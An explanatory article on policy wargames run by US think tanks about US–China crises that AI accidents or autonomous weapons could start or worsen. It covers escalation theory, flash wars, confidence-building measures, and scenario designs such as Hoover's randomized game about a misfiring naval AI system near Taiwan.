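# Think-tank wargames of US–China crises started by AI accidents or AI-enabled weapons

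## What these exercises are and why they are run

In a policy wargame, people play decision-makers in a conflict or crisis while the organizers record their choices. No troops move, and the game usually needs only a conference room and a written scenario. Since about 2020, several American national-security think tanks have used such games to study how the United States and China might handle a crisis that an artificial intelligence (AI) system starts or makes worse. Some games name the two countries, and others use invented states with a similar rivalry. Most are tabletop exercises, the simplest kind of wargame, in which players talk through a scenario and state their decisions.

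### How a game works

In autumn 2025, the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, ran a game in Washington in which political staffers and China specialists played the most senior officers of the Chinese military. Joshua Keating, a Vox journalist who also played, recounts the organizers' opening briefing in *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026). The scenario is set in May 2026. Washington has announced a package of missiles for Taiwan, Beijing has responded with large exercises, and an American aircraft carrier has arrived. China's maritime militia (fishing and civilian vessels that act under state direction) has fired on an American helicopter, hurting nobody. The commander of the Chinese naval force now wants permission to switch on a new AI system that can coordinate the defenses of all his ships and open fire on threats. The system was 95 percent accurate in tests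 but has never been used in combat.

The players argued, then advised President Xi Jinping to switch the system on, provided that a person approved every shot. A few days later in the scenario, it malfunctioned and killed Americans, leaving the players with a much worse crisis.

A move is one round of briefing, discussion and decision. The organizers, called the control team, write the scenario, feed in events and judge the results of the players' choices. Games vary a good deal in how much those choices affect the story. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a related Hoover game in which players on the American side advised their president on whether to use an AI weapon. The scripted president used it regardless of their advice, so that every team faced the same accident in the second move. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) used a similarly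 fixed script in the game behind its *Algorithmic Stability*. People played one country, and the control team decided all of the rival's actions in advance, each more violent than the last. This design, which CSIS calls 1.5-sided, lets organizers compare groups that have faced identical events, but players never find out whether a softer response would have calmed the other side.

A fixed script also lets organizers run experiments. They can vary one detail of the scenario, called a treatment, at random between groups and see whether it changes what players do. CSIS gave two groups the same packet of documents except for the intelligence estimate of the rival's AI. Hoover varied how accurate the weapon was and how well its crew had trained.

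Players work from prepared materials. In the game that Lamparth and colleagues studied, they played the president's National Security Council and received a scenario brief, a reader on military capabilities and a menu of responses that ranged from diplomacy to invasion. The president's priorities were, in order, to protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier and its escorts, and avoid an escalating crisis with China. The players' tasks included recommending rules of engagement, the orders that govern when forces may open fire. The priorities conflict, since the surest way to protect a ship may be to shoot early, which risks escalation, and the designers intended there to be no best answer.

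Experts often dispute a scenario's premise, and organizers try to prevent this. The instructions for the exercise in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025) urged players not to "fight the scenario" and to suspend disbelief within reason. After the last move, players step out of their roles and explain their decisions in a debrief. Some organizers also give them questionnaires before and after play. The players' explanations can be as valuable as their decisions. A contributor to War on the Rocks, an online magazine on strategy, pointed out that players bring professional habits and tolerances for risk that may never surface in an interview.

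### Who runs them, who plays and who pays

Besides Hoover and CSIS, the small circle of organizers includes RAND, a nonprofit research organization in California with long ties to the Pentagon; the Center for a New American Security (CNAS); the Atlantic Council; and the Institute for Security and Technology. People move between them. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs Hoover's wargaming program, and Thomas Shugart, a retired submarine commander at CNAS, built an exercise on rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft, according to Breaking Defense. Hoover is part of a university but has an office in Washington, where it held a public panel in October 2025 on AI in US–China crises.

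The players are mostly people who have worked in or near government. Hoover's game with the American team drew 214 players from universities, the intelligence agencies, the armed forces and civilian departments, and divided them into 48 teams. CSIS used 29 players, each with at least ten years in national security. More than 60 senior officials, technical experts and members of civil society attended the Institute for Security and Technology's workshop in Washington in April 2025. Members of Congress have also played. At a CSIS exercise in July 2026, they weighed responses to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure, which DiMolfetta (2026) covered in *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*. Chinese players are rare, so Americans usually play the Chinese side or the control team scripts it. Some games have no human players, and researchers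 instead give the scenario to a language model, an AI system that produces text, and record its choices.

CSIS says it ran its 2023 game with funding from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a Pentagon agency that deals with weapons of mass destruction, and the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a private foundation.

### How AI starts or worsens a crisis

In the simplest scenarios, a weapon fires when it should not. For example, an American destroyer near Taiwan might have its guns on automatic when a Chinese fishing boat swerves to clear a net. The software classifies the swerve as an attack, and the guns kill the fishing crew. This is an AI accident, meaning harm caused by an AI system doing something its operators did not intend. The setting is plausible. CNAS's *The U.S. and China Need Ground Rules for AI Dangers* (2022) pointed out that both countries require a human decision in nuclear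 command, but not in the shipboard defenses that might be used in a naval confrontation.

The usual safeguard is to keep a human in the loop, so that the machine may choose a target but a person must approve the shot. Keating's team chose that setting, but in the script the system opened fire anyway.

AI can also do damage without controlling a weapon, by misleading people who rely on it for warning or advice. For example, a program that sorts satellite images might wrongly report to Chinese commanders that crews on Guam are loading nuclear bombs onto American aircraft, when the crates hold engine parts. Something similar seems to have happened in 2026. CNN reported, in a story carried by The Straits Times as *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), that American forces in the Middle East prepared to intercept a Chinese vessel because intelligence indicated that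 it was carrying components for nuclear weapons. Officials called off the operation after finding that an analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One source said the intelligence report "almost started a war," but all four of the story's sources were anonymous.

An enemy may cause such an error on purpose. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023) considered attackers who corrupt an algorithm's input data and so paralyze leaders or push them into a step they would not otherwise take. Bad advice is most dangerous in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of attack and carry launch orders.

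Bad advice does more harm when people believe it. Psychologists call the habit of trusting a machine too much automation bias. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, cites experiments in which people with a good but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid. The aided group missed events that the aid did not flag, and followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other, fully reliable indicators. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, is a counterexample. In 1983 his computers reported incoming American missiles, and he correctly judged the report a malfunction.

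The remaining way a crisis can start is misattribution, which means blaming an incident on the wrong actor or taking an accident for a deliberate act. For example, criminals in a third country might use an AI program to shut down a Taiwanese port, and Taipei and Washington might blame Beijing. When an uncrewed system (a ship, submarine or aircraft with nobody aboard, steered remotely or by its own software) opens fire, the side under fire has to guess whether a leader ordered it, a commander misjudged the settings, or the software failed. Human crews also act without orders, which raises similar doubts, but the other side can at least ask what the crew intended.

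### Escalation, and two ways of stumbling into it

Strategists picture a worsening crisis as a climb up a ladder. Herman Kahn of RAND drew up the best-known escalation ladder in 1965, with 44 rungs. It starts with a nonviolent cold war, reaches limited nuclear use at around the fifteenth rung and ends in an all-out nuclear "spasm." In many wargames, the organizers score players' choices roughly by how far up such a ladder they go.

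The games are mostly about escalation that nobody wanted, which the field divides into two types. Accidental escalation happens when an unplanned event makes a crisis worse, such as a destroyer's guns firing unintentionally and killing fishermen. Inadvertent escalation happens when one side makes a crisis worse through a planned act whose effect on the other side it did not foresee. For example, Washington might send extra surveillance drones to learn what is going on, and Beijing might take them for the first step of an attack. Better testing might prevent the guns from firing, but it would not help with the drones, which worked as intended. Preventing that kind of escalation requires some way of making intentions clear.

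AI makes the distinction less clear. An autonomous ship may follow its programming exactly and still do something that no commander on the spot would have done, in which case the act is neither a malfunction nor anyone's deliberate choice.

### The "flash war" and the 2021 analysis

One afternoon in 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 9 percent within minutes, then recovered in less than an hour. Investigators blamed trading programs that reacted to one another's sales faster than people could step in. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official now at CNAS, used this "flash crash" in his book *Army of None* as a model for what he called a flash war. In a flash war, each side lets its machines respond immediately because waiting for a human could mean losing a ship. One machine responds to a supposed threat, the other side's machine registers the response as an attack and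 returns fire, and several rounds may pass before either government knows of the first. The result can be a disaster even if every program works as designed, and no outside authority can halt the fighting between two navies the way a stock exchange can suspend trading.

Scharre and Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later served in the Pentagon, set out the wider case in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). Part of their concern was that fighting could become too fast for people to control, which Chinese writers had begun to call a battlefield "singularity" and some Americans "hyperwar." They thought competition might push militaries into this even if none of them liked it, because a military that keeps a person in the decision risks being slower than an enemy that does not. The same pressure tempts militaries to cut testing short.

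Horowitz and Scharre's other arguments would hold even in a slow crisis. AI systems that do very well in the laboratory can fail when conditions change, and there is little data for training them on rare events such as a nuclear attack. The systems of 2021 also could not act on the kind of order given to forces in disputed waters, which Horowitz and Scharre put as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war." A human captain knows how to apply that order when something unexpected happens, but software follows rules written before the crisis. Leaders who agree to stop also cannot recall a machine that is out of radio contact, and the ability to operate without contact is one of the reasons for building such machines.

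Some of the worries in that last group have eased since 2021. AI systems now interpret loose instructions far better, but recalling them is as much of a problem as it was then, and a rival still has the same difficulty telling whether an action was ordered or was a mistake.

### Confidence-building measures

Horowitz and Scharre looked for a remedy in confidence-building measures, or CBMs: voluntary steps between rivals, such as a notification or a rule of conduct, meant to prevent misreading and accidents. They differ from arms control, in which states agree to give up or limit a weapon. CBMs traditionally come in four kinds:

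- exchanging information, including direct lines of communication;
- admitting observers and inspections;
- "rules of the road" for military operations;
- limits on the readiness and operations of forces.

The idea of confidence-building measures (CBMs) took shape after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union saw a shared interest in avoiding war by mistake. They agreed on a hotline between their leaders in June 1963. In 1972 they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restricted dangerous maneuvers and harassment between their navies and set up regular consultations. A European security conference at Helsinki made CBMs a formal category in 1975. The record since then is mixed. India and China had several such agreements for their disputed border but still fought there in 2020. Both sides mostly kept their promise not to use firearms, though, which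 probably limited the deaths.

Horowitz and Scharre then outlined measures for military AI, and some later games presented players with similar rules. Shugart explains in CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) that he included them because most militaries have little experience with uncrewed systems, which makes accidents and miscalculation more likely.

### The case that AI may calm a crisis

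Some analysts doubt that AI makes escalation more likely. Rivals often fight because they misjudge each other's strength or resolve, so technology that gives them more information should make such conflicts rarer. CSIS argues that algorithms are likely to support deterrence if they reduce uncertainty. In 2021, Horowitz and Scharre acknowledged this possibility, but thought software might equally make military power harder to measure.

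Horowitz returned to the subject in 2026, mainly with nuclear weapons in mind, and noted that a system that detects a missile launch sooner gives a leader more time to think, and so less reason to strike first on a false warning. He also doubted that states would be as careless as the pessimists assume, because militaries want weapons that work and leaders dislike giving up control in a crisis. People also make deadly mistakes when they are tired or frightened.

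The same software can produce the speed that Scharre fears or the speed that Horowitz welcomes, depending on whether leaders use the time they gain to think or hand the decision to the machine. Horowitz expects this choice to change as a technology matures. People trust a new system too much, then too little after it disappoints them, and about as much as it deserves only once they have experience with it. On this view, a crisis is most dangerous in the first period, but the second is also dangerous because officials may ignore a machine that has correctly identified a false alarm.

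The dispute is therefore about human behavior, and there is little history to settle it. No two nuclear powers have fought a war using AI on the scale described in the scenarios. In *Tabletop Exercise Takeaways*, CSIS's nuclear program similarly explained that it ran games on advanced surveillance technology because real cases were very few or badly outdated. A game at least shows what experienced people do under some pressure, although choices made in a conference room are weaker evidence than choices made in a real crisis.

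Organizers have run these games for different reasons. CSIS complained that claims about flash wars rested on literature reviews, imagined scenarios and games meant to illustrate a point, so it designed its own game as an experiment to test those claims. RAND's earlier game was more exploratory. For *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues gave players forces that included autonomous systems and watched how threats, signals and misunderstandings changed when machines made some of the decisions.

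## Open-ended games with autonomous forces

In an open-ended or free-play game, the players on each side choose their own course, and the control team works out what happens when their plans collide. RAND and the Atlantic Council have each published a game of this kind in which machines did some of the fighting between the United States and China. RAND's game, published in 2020, was about deterrence, which means persuading a rival not to act by making the likely consequences look too severe. The Atlantic Council's players met in November 2025 to find out whether one type of undersea drone would help defend Taiwan.

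### RAND's game in East Asia

Wong and colleagues set their game in a future East Asia where China, the United States and American allies such as Japan and South Korea had all deployed large numbers of autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, published a move-by-move account of the game in December 2020. The "thinking machines" in the title of RAND's report included drones and stand-alone software, such as programs that advise a commander or repel cyberattacks faster than a person could follow.

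China left many battlefield decisions to AI and had a central advisory system called Laoshi, but its fleet had modernized slowly and most of its vessels still carried crews. The United States and Japan kept people in charge of decisions but relied mostly on uncrewed systems at the front.

China opened by declaring that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi. The attack had little effect because the carrier was not modern enough to depend on Laoshi. The Americans and Japanese then held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, and switched the missile defenses on their warships to fully autonomous, while China only watched.

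On instructions from its AI, China next sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans saw no point in this odd move, and the blockade failed. China then escalated to unrestricted submarine operations, using AI and ship-launched drones to keep Japanese civilian vessels in port. This led to the sinking of an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.

The United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. Nobody had died until the American and Japanese side decided that China's behavior was unacceptable and sank a Chinese submarine with its crew. China retaliated with a full-scale missile attack on the American and Japanese ships near the Senkakus, causing damage and casualties. The surviving ships withdrew out of missile range, China declared victory, and the game ended. The Americans said that if play had continued, they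 would have considered attacking China's carriers.

The crisis had been getting worse for several moves before the attack on the submarine made it deadly. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation suggests that attacks on empty cargo ships and aircraft may have looked low-risk to the Chinese side because they killed nobody. But they drew more anti-submarine forces into the area, and those forces eventually found a crewed submarine. This was inadvertent escalation rather than an accident, since China's attacks were deliberate.

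### How RAND explained the escalation

RAND's explanation centers on how each side combined people and machines. The American and Japanese forces were close to the safer arrangement, in which people make the decisions and machines do the fighting. Someone can stop to think before each step, and losses are financial rather than human, so there is less pressure to retaliate. The Chinese forces were close to the more dangerous arrangement, in which machines make the decisions and people are in the line of fire. Events can then move too fast for anyone to intervene, and any miscalculation may kill someone.

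The safer arrangement left the United States and Japan reacting for most of the game, because holding back let China decide when to escalate. RAND considered this a real problem for any military that wants to keep a human in the loop.

The game is weak evidence for this theory, though. It included only one pairing, and the two sides differed in much more than their use of machines. China was trying to change the situation in the region and its opponents were trying to preserve it, which may alone explain why China usually moved first. Different people also played each side.

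RAND also reported that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account does not clearly show where this happened, and gives more weight to the puzzling blockade and to how readily China attacked uncrewed targets. The most consequential decision in the game, to sink the submarine, seems to have been made deliberately by people who had run out of patience.

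In RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), Burgess Laird, who also contributed to RAND's study, argued that a government facing weapons able to attack at machine speed may fear losing much of its force before it can respond, which gives it a reason to strike first. Laird was writing about the United States and Russia, but most of the argument applies to any two nuclear powers. Laird also feared that leaders would lose control once fighting began, much as in Scharre's flash war. Commanders want to act before the enemy can react, which makes sense against a weak opponent, but leaders facing a nuclear-armed one also need time to keep control of events.

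Laird worried most about drone swarms destroying radars, air defenses and command posts to win a conventional battle. These often serve a country's nuclear forces as well as its conventional ones, so its government might conclude that its nuclear weapons were the real target and use them while it still could. This risk had little to do with speed. RAND's game ended well short of such an escalation.

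### Signals sent by machines, and signals machines miss

RAND concluded from the game that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. The likely reason is that an attack on a warship with 300 sailors aboard would kill some of them, and their government would find it very hard not to respond. Destroying a drone doesn't create the same pressure, and China's readiness to shoot down uncrewed aircraft fits this explanation.

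An article in The Forge, an Australian defense publication, describes a long-running dispute over whether uncrewed systems restrain escalation by putting fewer people at risk or make unintended escalation more likely. The article supports the second view. Both effects appeared in RAND's game. When the empty cargo ship sank, the United States and Japan sent submarine hunters but did not yet kill anyone, and they might have hit back harder if a crew had died. But the absence of crews may also have made China more willing to attack, and after it shot down the uncrewed aircraft, its opponents sank the submarine.

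RAND also found that replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker security commitment. This finding and the one about deterrence may concern different audiences, which would explain why they seem to conflict. An ally might accept a large fleet of drones as proof of American commitment, while a rival might see a fleet it can attack with little risk. RAND left the question open and warned that autonomous systems could affect America's ability to reassure its allies.

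The players invented their own way to signal resolve, which was to change how much autonomy their systems had. The Americans and Japanese did this with their missile defenses near the Senkakus. It is like throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken, because the response no longer depends on a person who might lose their nerve. But a rival cannot see a software setting and has little reason to believe an announcement about one. China's decision to watch the exercise could mean that the signal worked, that it failed, or that China did not notice it.

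RAND expected machines to be worse than people at understanding human signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis. It listed this among the study's implications, separately from its observations of the game, so it is best read as an argument. Laird reasoned that if one side reduced its attacks to make room for talks, a person might recognize the offer, but a weapon programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity could take this for weakness and press forward. The same weapon might mistake a show of resolve for preparations to attack. Restraint is especially easy to miss because it consists largely of not acting.

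The Americans in the game could not work out why the AI had sent one destroyer to one port, though there may have been a reason. The Chinese side might not have been able to tell them, since even the users of such software may be unable to explain its advice.

RAND recommended that militaries assess the escalation risk of a new weapon, or a new way of using one, before fielding it. It also suggested studying cases in which autonomous systems had hit friendly or civilian targets.

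### What has changed since 2020

Some of the game's assumptions are now out of date. In 2020 neither the United States nor China had autonomous forces deployed forward on a large scale, so RAND's players had to imagine most of their equipment. Since then, Russia and Ukraine have used uncrewed aircraft in huge numbers. According to National Security Journal, American forces in the Middle East had attack drones costing about $35,000 each in November 2025. AI advice is no longer hypothetical either, as the episode of the misidentified Chinese cargo showed.

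The assumption that China's fleet would be technologically backward has held up less well. In RAND's game, China relied on crewed forces because it had modernized slowly, while its opponents could send uncrewed ones. By 2026, the Atlantic Council was starting from the opposite premise, that China was building weapons so quickly that the United States needed cheap drones to keep up.

It is also uncertain whether China would delegate more to machines than the United States would. In the Hoover Institution's 2025 game, the Americans who played Chinese officers insisted that a person approve every shot. They may have misjudged China, but RAND's players may have too.

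RAND's safer arrangement, in which people decide and machines fight, requires a working connection between the two, a practical difficulty that has become more prominent. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan*, on the Pentagon's Replicator program for fielding autonomous weapons quickly, predicts that an enemy will make communication impossible in some areas. It concludes that the defense of Taiwan needs weapons that can finish a mission without human control. If so, a real war would push the United States toward the arrangement that RAND thought more dangerous.

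The argument about signals also needs updating, because Wong and colleagues wrote before modern language models, which can read a diplomatic statement and recognize an offer to talk. Such software at a headquarters might detect restraint that the programs of 2020 would have missed. It would not help a small underwater drone that is out of radio contact, the kind the Atlantic Council studied.

### Aquatic Tiger

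*Aquatic Tiger* (Garlauskas 2026) describes a two-day game about a conflict over Taiwan a few years from now. A former senior Pentagon executive led the American team, and a former defense intelligence analyst who had specialized in China's military led the Chinese team. The other participants included former officials, scholars and people from industry. A control team judged the results and played every other country, including Taiwan. Albacore, a company that develops autonomous undersea vehicles, provided money and technical input but did not help write the report.

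Only the American team had the vehicles. Militaries have not yet fielded them in large numbers or used them in combat, so the organizers had to assume what the vehicles could do. The vehicles were small, cheap submarines controlled by AI, with a range of more than 1,000 kilometers. Crews could launch them from a truck, a ship or an aircraft, and fit them with sensors, equipment for dealing with mines, or an explosive warhead. They kept radio silence to stay hidden, so they depended on instructions loaded before departure. They were slower than crewed submarines, carried less and were worse at interpreting their surroundings.

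The scenario began with China putting heavy military pressure on Taiwan. A Chinese military aircraft collided with a Taiwanese drone and crashed, and Chinese fighters then shot down three more drones. On the first turn, the Chinese team declared a quarantine that required all ships and aircraft bound for Taiwan to stop on the mainland for inspection. The American team sent undersea vehicles and other surveillance forces to the area to show resolve, but the Chinese team did not change its plans. Some of the vehicles were openly military, while others operated deniably or under the names of contractors and research groups.

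On the second turn, a Chinese frigate sank a Taiwanese coast guard vessel. Soon afterward the frigate exploded and sank, apparently after a torpedo or an undersea drone hit it. Garlauskas leaves open who was responsible. The Chinese team assumed that the United States was involved, declared a full blockade and attacked bases on Taiwan.

By the third turn the two countries were at war. China destroyed the American undersea vehicles in the shallow Taiwan Strait faster than replacements could arrive. The vehicles did better in the Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines, where swarms sank Chinese ships. At the northern end of the Taiwan Strait they were the main American force contesting Chinese control, because the American team would not risk its few attack submarines there. The war was still escalating when play ended.

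The vehicles gave the American team some surveillance, some help with mines and a useful ambush weapon. To the Chinese team they were a nuisance to clear away, perhaps with something as simple as fishing nets. Garlauskas and the other contributors judged them useful but not decisive, even though a manufacturer helped pay for the game. They expected the vehicles to contribute most far from Taiwan, for example by blocking Chinese ports, and least against an invasion of the island. They left China's possible use of similar vehicles for later study.

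Like RAND, the Atlantic Council found uncrewed forces to be weak signals, but partly for a different reason. The leader of the American team thought the vehicles were much better for quietly taking up positions than for showing resolve, because hardly anyone would see them. Other equipment also took better pictures for publication. This part of the finding is about stealth and would also apply to a crewed submarine. The lack of a crew mattered too, because the Chinese team destroyed the vehicles with little concern about the American response.

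### Escalation without accidents

Aquatic Tiger's organizers wanted to know who would do well once a crisis or war was under way and what the new vehicles would contribute, so when China destroyed undersea vehicles, the main issue was how quickly the United States could replace them. The players escalated a great deal, but the organizers were not trying to find out why. RAND's central concern was how a crisis gets out of hand, so its researchers treated China's shooting down of uncrewed aircraft in their game as a step toward war.

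After the frigate sank, the Chinese team had to decide quickly who had attacked it, and its answer led it to escalate from a quarantine to a blockade with air and missile strikes. The team's leader later explained that Beijing would probably treat an attack by Taiwan's own undersea drones as part of a domestic conflict, and might avoid hitting American forces. An American attack would probably lead to a larger exchange of fire between China and the United States.

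In the game, the Chinese team blamed the United States for sinking the frigate, and doubt about who was responsible did not make it cautious. The American team's leader acknowledged that ambiguity lost much of its political value once China assumed that the vehicles were American. This counts against the conclusion by Garlauskas and the other contributors that the vehicles' unclear origin is an advantage because it limits the risk of escalation. Deniability may still help with spying, where the stakes are lower.

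Accidents played almost no part in the game. The collision between the aircraft and the drone happened in the backstory, before the players made any decisions. Garlauskas reports no vehicle that malfunctioned or attacked the wrong ship, and says the game did not explore how anyone would authorize individual autonomous attacks. This is a large omission because the weapon is out of contact when it finds its target. The report notes that Pentagon restrictions on autonomous attacks might be difficult to satisfy without communications.

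The report's technical discussion shows how an AI accident might happen, although the organizers were studying something else. The vehicle's mast is about one meter high, so the one-to-two-meter waves common in the open ocean often block its view. It has trouble judging distance, or identifying a ship more than a few nautical miles away. Its sonar is of limited use in the crowded waters along the Chinese coast. Its battery allows only a short dash at high speed, so it cannot easily approach for a closer look and then start again. It could therefore sink a fishing boat or a neutral freighter, and its commanders might find out after most others did.

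### What one free-play game can establish

Free play is good at revealing mechanisms that nobody had thought of, because opposing players have good reason to surprise one another, while a script contains only what its writers have imagined. An analyst listing the dangers of military AI in 2020 would probably have included false alarms and excessive speed, but would have had more trouble imagining a computer-ordered blockade of one port that baffles the other side, or commanders who use autonomy settings as a threat. Free play also shows how separate problems combine. In RAND's game, cheap targets led to more attacks, which brought in submarine hunters, and these killed a crew.

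A single game provides very little evidence of how likely any of this is. If something happens in the only game played, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true frequency runs from about 2.5 percent to 100 percent. Failing to see something is just as uninformative, because a mechanism that would appear in three games out of ten has a 70 percent chance of not appearing in a single game. These figures understate the uncertainty because they treat games as random samples of real crises.

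Players and organizers also skew the results. Contributors to War on the Rocks have pointed out that wargames usually involve few runs and many uncontrolled variables, since they are expensive to run, and that they give players a strong bias toward action that they would not have in real life. People who have set aside two days to test a new weapon would learn little about it if both sides waited, so they have a reason to act. Both games ended in open fighting, but this is therefore weak evidence that a real crisis would.

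The control team's rulings can also affect a game's results. In Aquatic Tiger, the control team ruled that a single undersea vehicle would do limited damage to a large ship. The leader of the American team later argued that this undervalued the vehicles, which in large numbers could act as a movable minefield. A different ruling might have changed the third turn and some of the report's conclusions, even if the players had made the same choices.

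In both games, teams lost crewed ships shortly before the worst escalation. Losing machines also led to escalation in RAND's game, where the loss of uncrewed aircraft was enough to provoke the sinking of the submarine. In Aquatic Tiger, China lost a crewed ship when the frigate sank, but the sinking also looked to the Chinese team like American intervention, and either fact could have provoked its response. Finding out which mattered would take many groups playing the same crisis, some losing a crewed ship and some an uncrewed one, with everything else the same. Randomized games make this comparison possible, but the organizers have to give up much of the freedom that produced the surprises.

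## A randomized game about an AI weapon that misfires near Taiwan

In the Hoover Institution's game with the American team, the organizers randomly varied how accurate the AI weapon was, how well its crew had trained, and what China appeared to want after the accident. Everything else about the standoff near Taiwan was the same for all 48 teams.

Lamparth and colleagues published the results in a paper that mainly compares how language models play the same game with how the human teams played it. Its appendix reproduces the briefing and the answer forms, so a reader can follow the game step by step.

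### The standoff

The scenario is set in 2026 and builds over three months. In April, an unusually large group of Chinese bombers enters Taiwan's air defense identification zone, a buffer of airspace where Taiwan expects foreign aircraft to identify themselves. In May, Washington announces a package of missiles, artillery and command systems for Taiwan. American analysts think the package would make an invasion much less likely to succeed, but Taiwan might need up to 1,000 American advisers and trainers on the island to use it. In June, Chinese forces rehearse what looks like an amphibious invasion, at times inside Taiwan's own waters and airspace. The United States sends a carrier group led by the USS Ronald Reagan from Japan and another from San Diego.

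Both governments have reason to feel that waiting is risky. Beijing can expect an invasion to become harder once the missiles and advisers arrive, and Washington cannot rule out that the next exercise will be an actual invasion.

In the incident, the Chinese coast guard orders the Reagan's group to leave. Maritime militia boats cut close to its ships, and Chinese fighters fly overhead, locking their missile systems onto the ships and then unlocking them. An American destroyer with a mechanical fault tries to return to port past Chinese warships, and the militia boats crowd it even more. When a helicopter brings extra security personnel to the destroyer, the militia fires on it with light weapons. The shots cause no casualties or damage, and the American commander decides not to return fire.

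The ships' crews are overworked, their existing defenses react too slowly to so many boats and aircraft, and commanders are struggling to interpret their rules of engagement. If the players refuse the new AI system and tell the ships to carry on as before, they leave a real problem unsolved.

Each team played a Deputies Committee, the group of second-ranking officials who prepare advice for the president. The committee had six roles: the deputy national security adviser, who chaired; the deputy heads of defense, state and national intelligence; the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; and the commander of American forces in the Indo-Pacific. There were only 214 players for 48 teams, so some teams must have left roles empty or given one player more than one role. Teams planned for the next seven days using forces already in the region. They could ask for reinforcements but could not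 count on getting them in time.

### Move one: who decides when to shoot

The AI system connects the defensive weapons of every ship in the carrier group, distinguishes friend from foe and ranks the targets. It has passed all its required tests, but nobody has used it in a crisis. It can run entirely on its own or wait for a person to approve each shot. The players knew that full autonomy would make the group 25 to 30 percent more effective in combat because the system would fire faster. The president also ranked protecting American lives first and avoiding escalation last, below preventing damage to the ships, which favored full autonomy.

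Each team recommended orders from a list of seven and could tick as many as it liked. Four of the orders dealt with when American ships could shoot:

- fire at nearby Chinese vessels with whatever weapon the commander thinks suitable;
- hold fire unless fired upon;
- hold fire unless the president approves;
- hold fire at all costs.

The other three dealt with who would decide:

- the AI chooses the target and fires;
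- the AI chooses the target and a person decides whether to fire;
- people make both decisions.

Teams could combine these freely. For example, a team might tell the ships to hold fire unless fired upon and also let the AI fire by itself. That combination is less cautious than it looks, because the software would judge whether anyone had fired.

The organizers told some teams that the system had assessed threats correctly 70 to 85 percent of the time in tests, and told others 95 to 99 percent. They separately varied the crew's training and the system's safety testing. In the basic version, the whole crew had taken a computer-based course, only some had practiced on the system itself, and the safety tests had used simulations. In the thorough version, the crew was well trained and the tests had included stressful conditions much like those of the crisis. This second treatment therefore changed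 how much a team could trust both the crew and the accuracy figure.

The first move has four versions, which combine two levels of weapon accuracy with two levels of crew training. This lets researchers use every team to study both factors. To study accuracy, they can compare all the teams that had the more accurate weapon with all the teams that had the less accurate one, because random assignment should have spread the well-trained crews evenly between the two groups.

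### What 95 percent accuracy means in a crowded strait

Even a system that is 95 percent accurate is likely to make at least one error if it has to make many decisions, as a simple calculation that is not in the paper shows. If the system assesses each boat or aircraft correctly with probability *p*, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in *n* assessments is 1 − *p*ⁿ. For 100 assessments, that chance is 99.4 percent if the system is 95 percent accurate, and 63 percent if it is 99 percent accurate.

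In the script, hundreds of incidents occur within three days. Even a system that is 99 percent accurate has a 95 percent chance of making at least one mistake in 300 assessments. It would have to be more than 99.98 percent accurate to bring that chance below 5 percent.

Besides misfiring, the system could fail to recognize a real attack, and a single accuracy figure does not show how often it makes each kind of error. Errors are also unlikely to be independent. If the software misreads boats swerving around fishing nets once, it will probably misread them again. Such clustering lowers the chance of any error on a given day, but several errors may occur together.

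A recent case suggests how this can happen. On the first day of the war with Iran in 2026, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) says the likely cause was outdated data in the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's AI command system, although the system's exact role is still in question. American forces struck about 1,000 targets that day, including the school. Outdated data can cause errors in many targets at once, and testing how well the software reads its data would not reveal the problem. Keating also cites reports that Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying Hamas targets, was wrong as much as 10 percent of the time. That rate would fall between the error rates in Hoover's two versions, so neither is far-fetched.

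A person who approves each shot could catch some of these errors, but the job is harder than it sounds. Suppose that one approaching boat in 100 is really attacking, and that the system is 95 percent accurate about attackers and harmless boats alike. Out of 100 boats, it will probably flag the attacker and about five others. Five of every six alarms that reach the officer would then be false, and an officer who usually trusted the machine would usually be wrong. (This calculation is not in the paper either.)

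At Hoover's two accuracy levels, 100 assessments would produce 15 to 30 errors with the less accurate weapon and one to five with the more accurate one. Either weapon would more likely than not make at least one error in those 100 assessments. A team that thought a single dead fishing crew could start a war would therefore have had little reason to care which weapon it had.

### Move two: the president has already used it

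The scripted president switches the system on and sets it to fire automatically, whatever the committee advised. Three days later, a destroyer connected to the system opens fire on militia boats near the carrier and causes significant Chinese casualties. The organizers tell the players that the system did not perform as intended. In China, people immediately treat the dead fishermen as heroes, and social media users call on the government to punish the United States. American allies say nothing while they wait to see how Washington responds, and Taiwan's government is also silent.

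The Americans know the misfire was an accident, but the Chinese government may not believe them. A similar accident happened without AI in 1999, when American forces mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and caused a diplomatic crisis. Keating pointed out in *How AI could make wars go nuclear* that relations were comparatively friendly then and China's military was much smaller, and that a similar mistake today might start a war.

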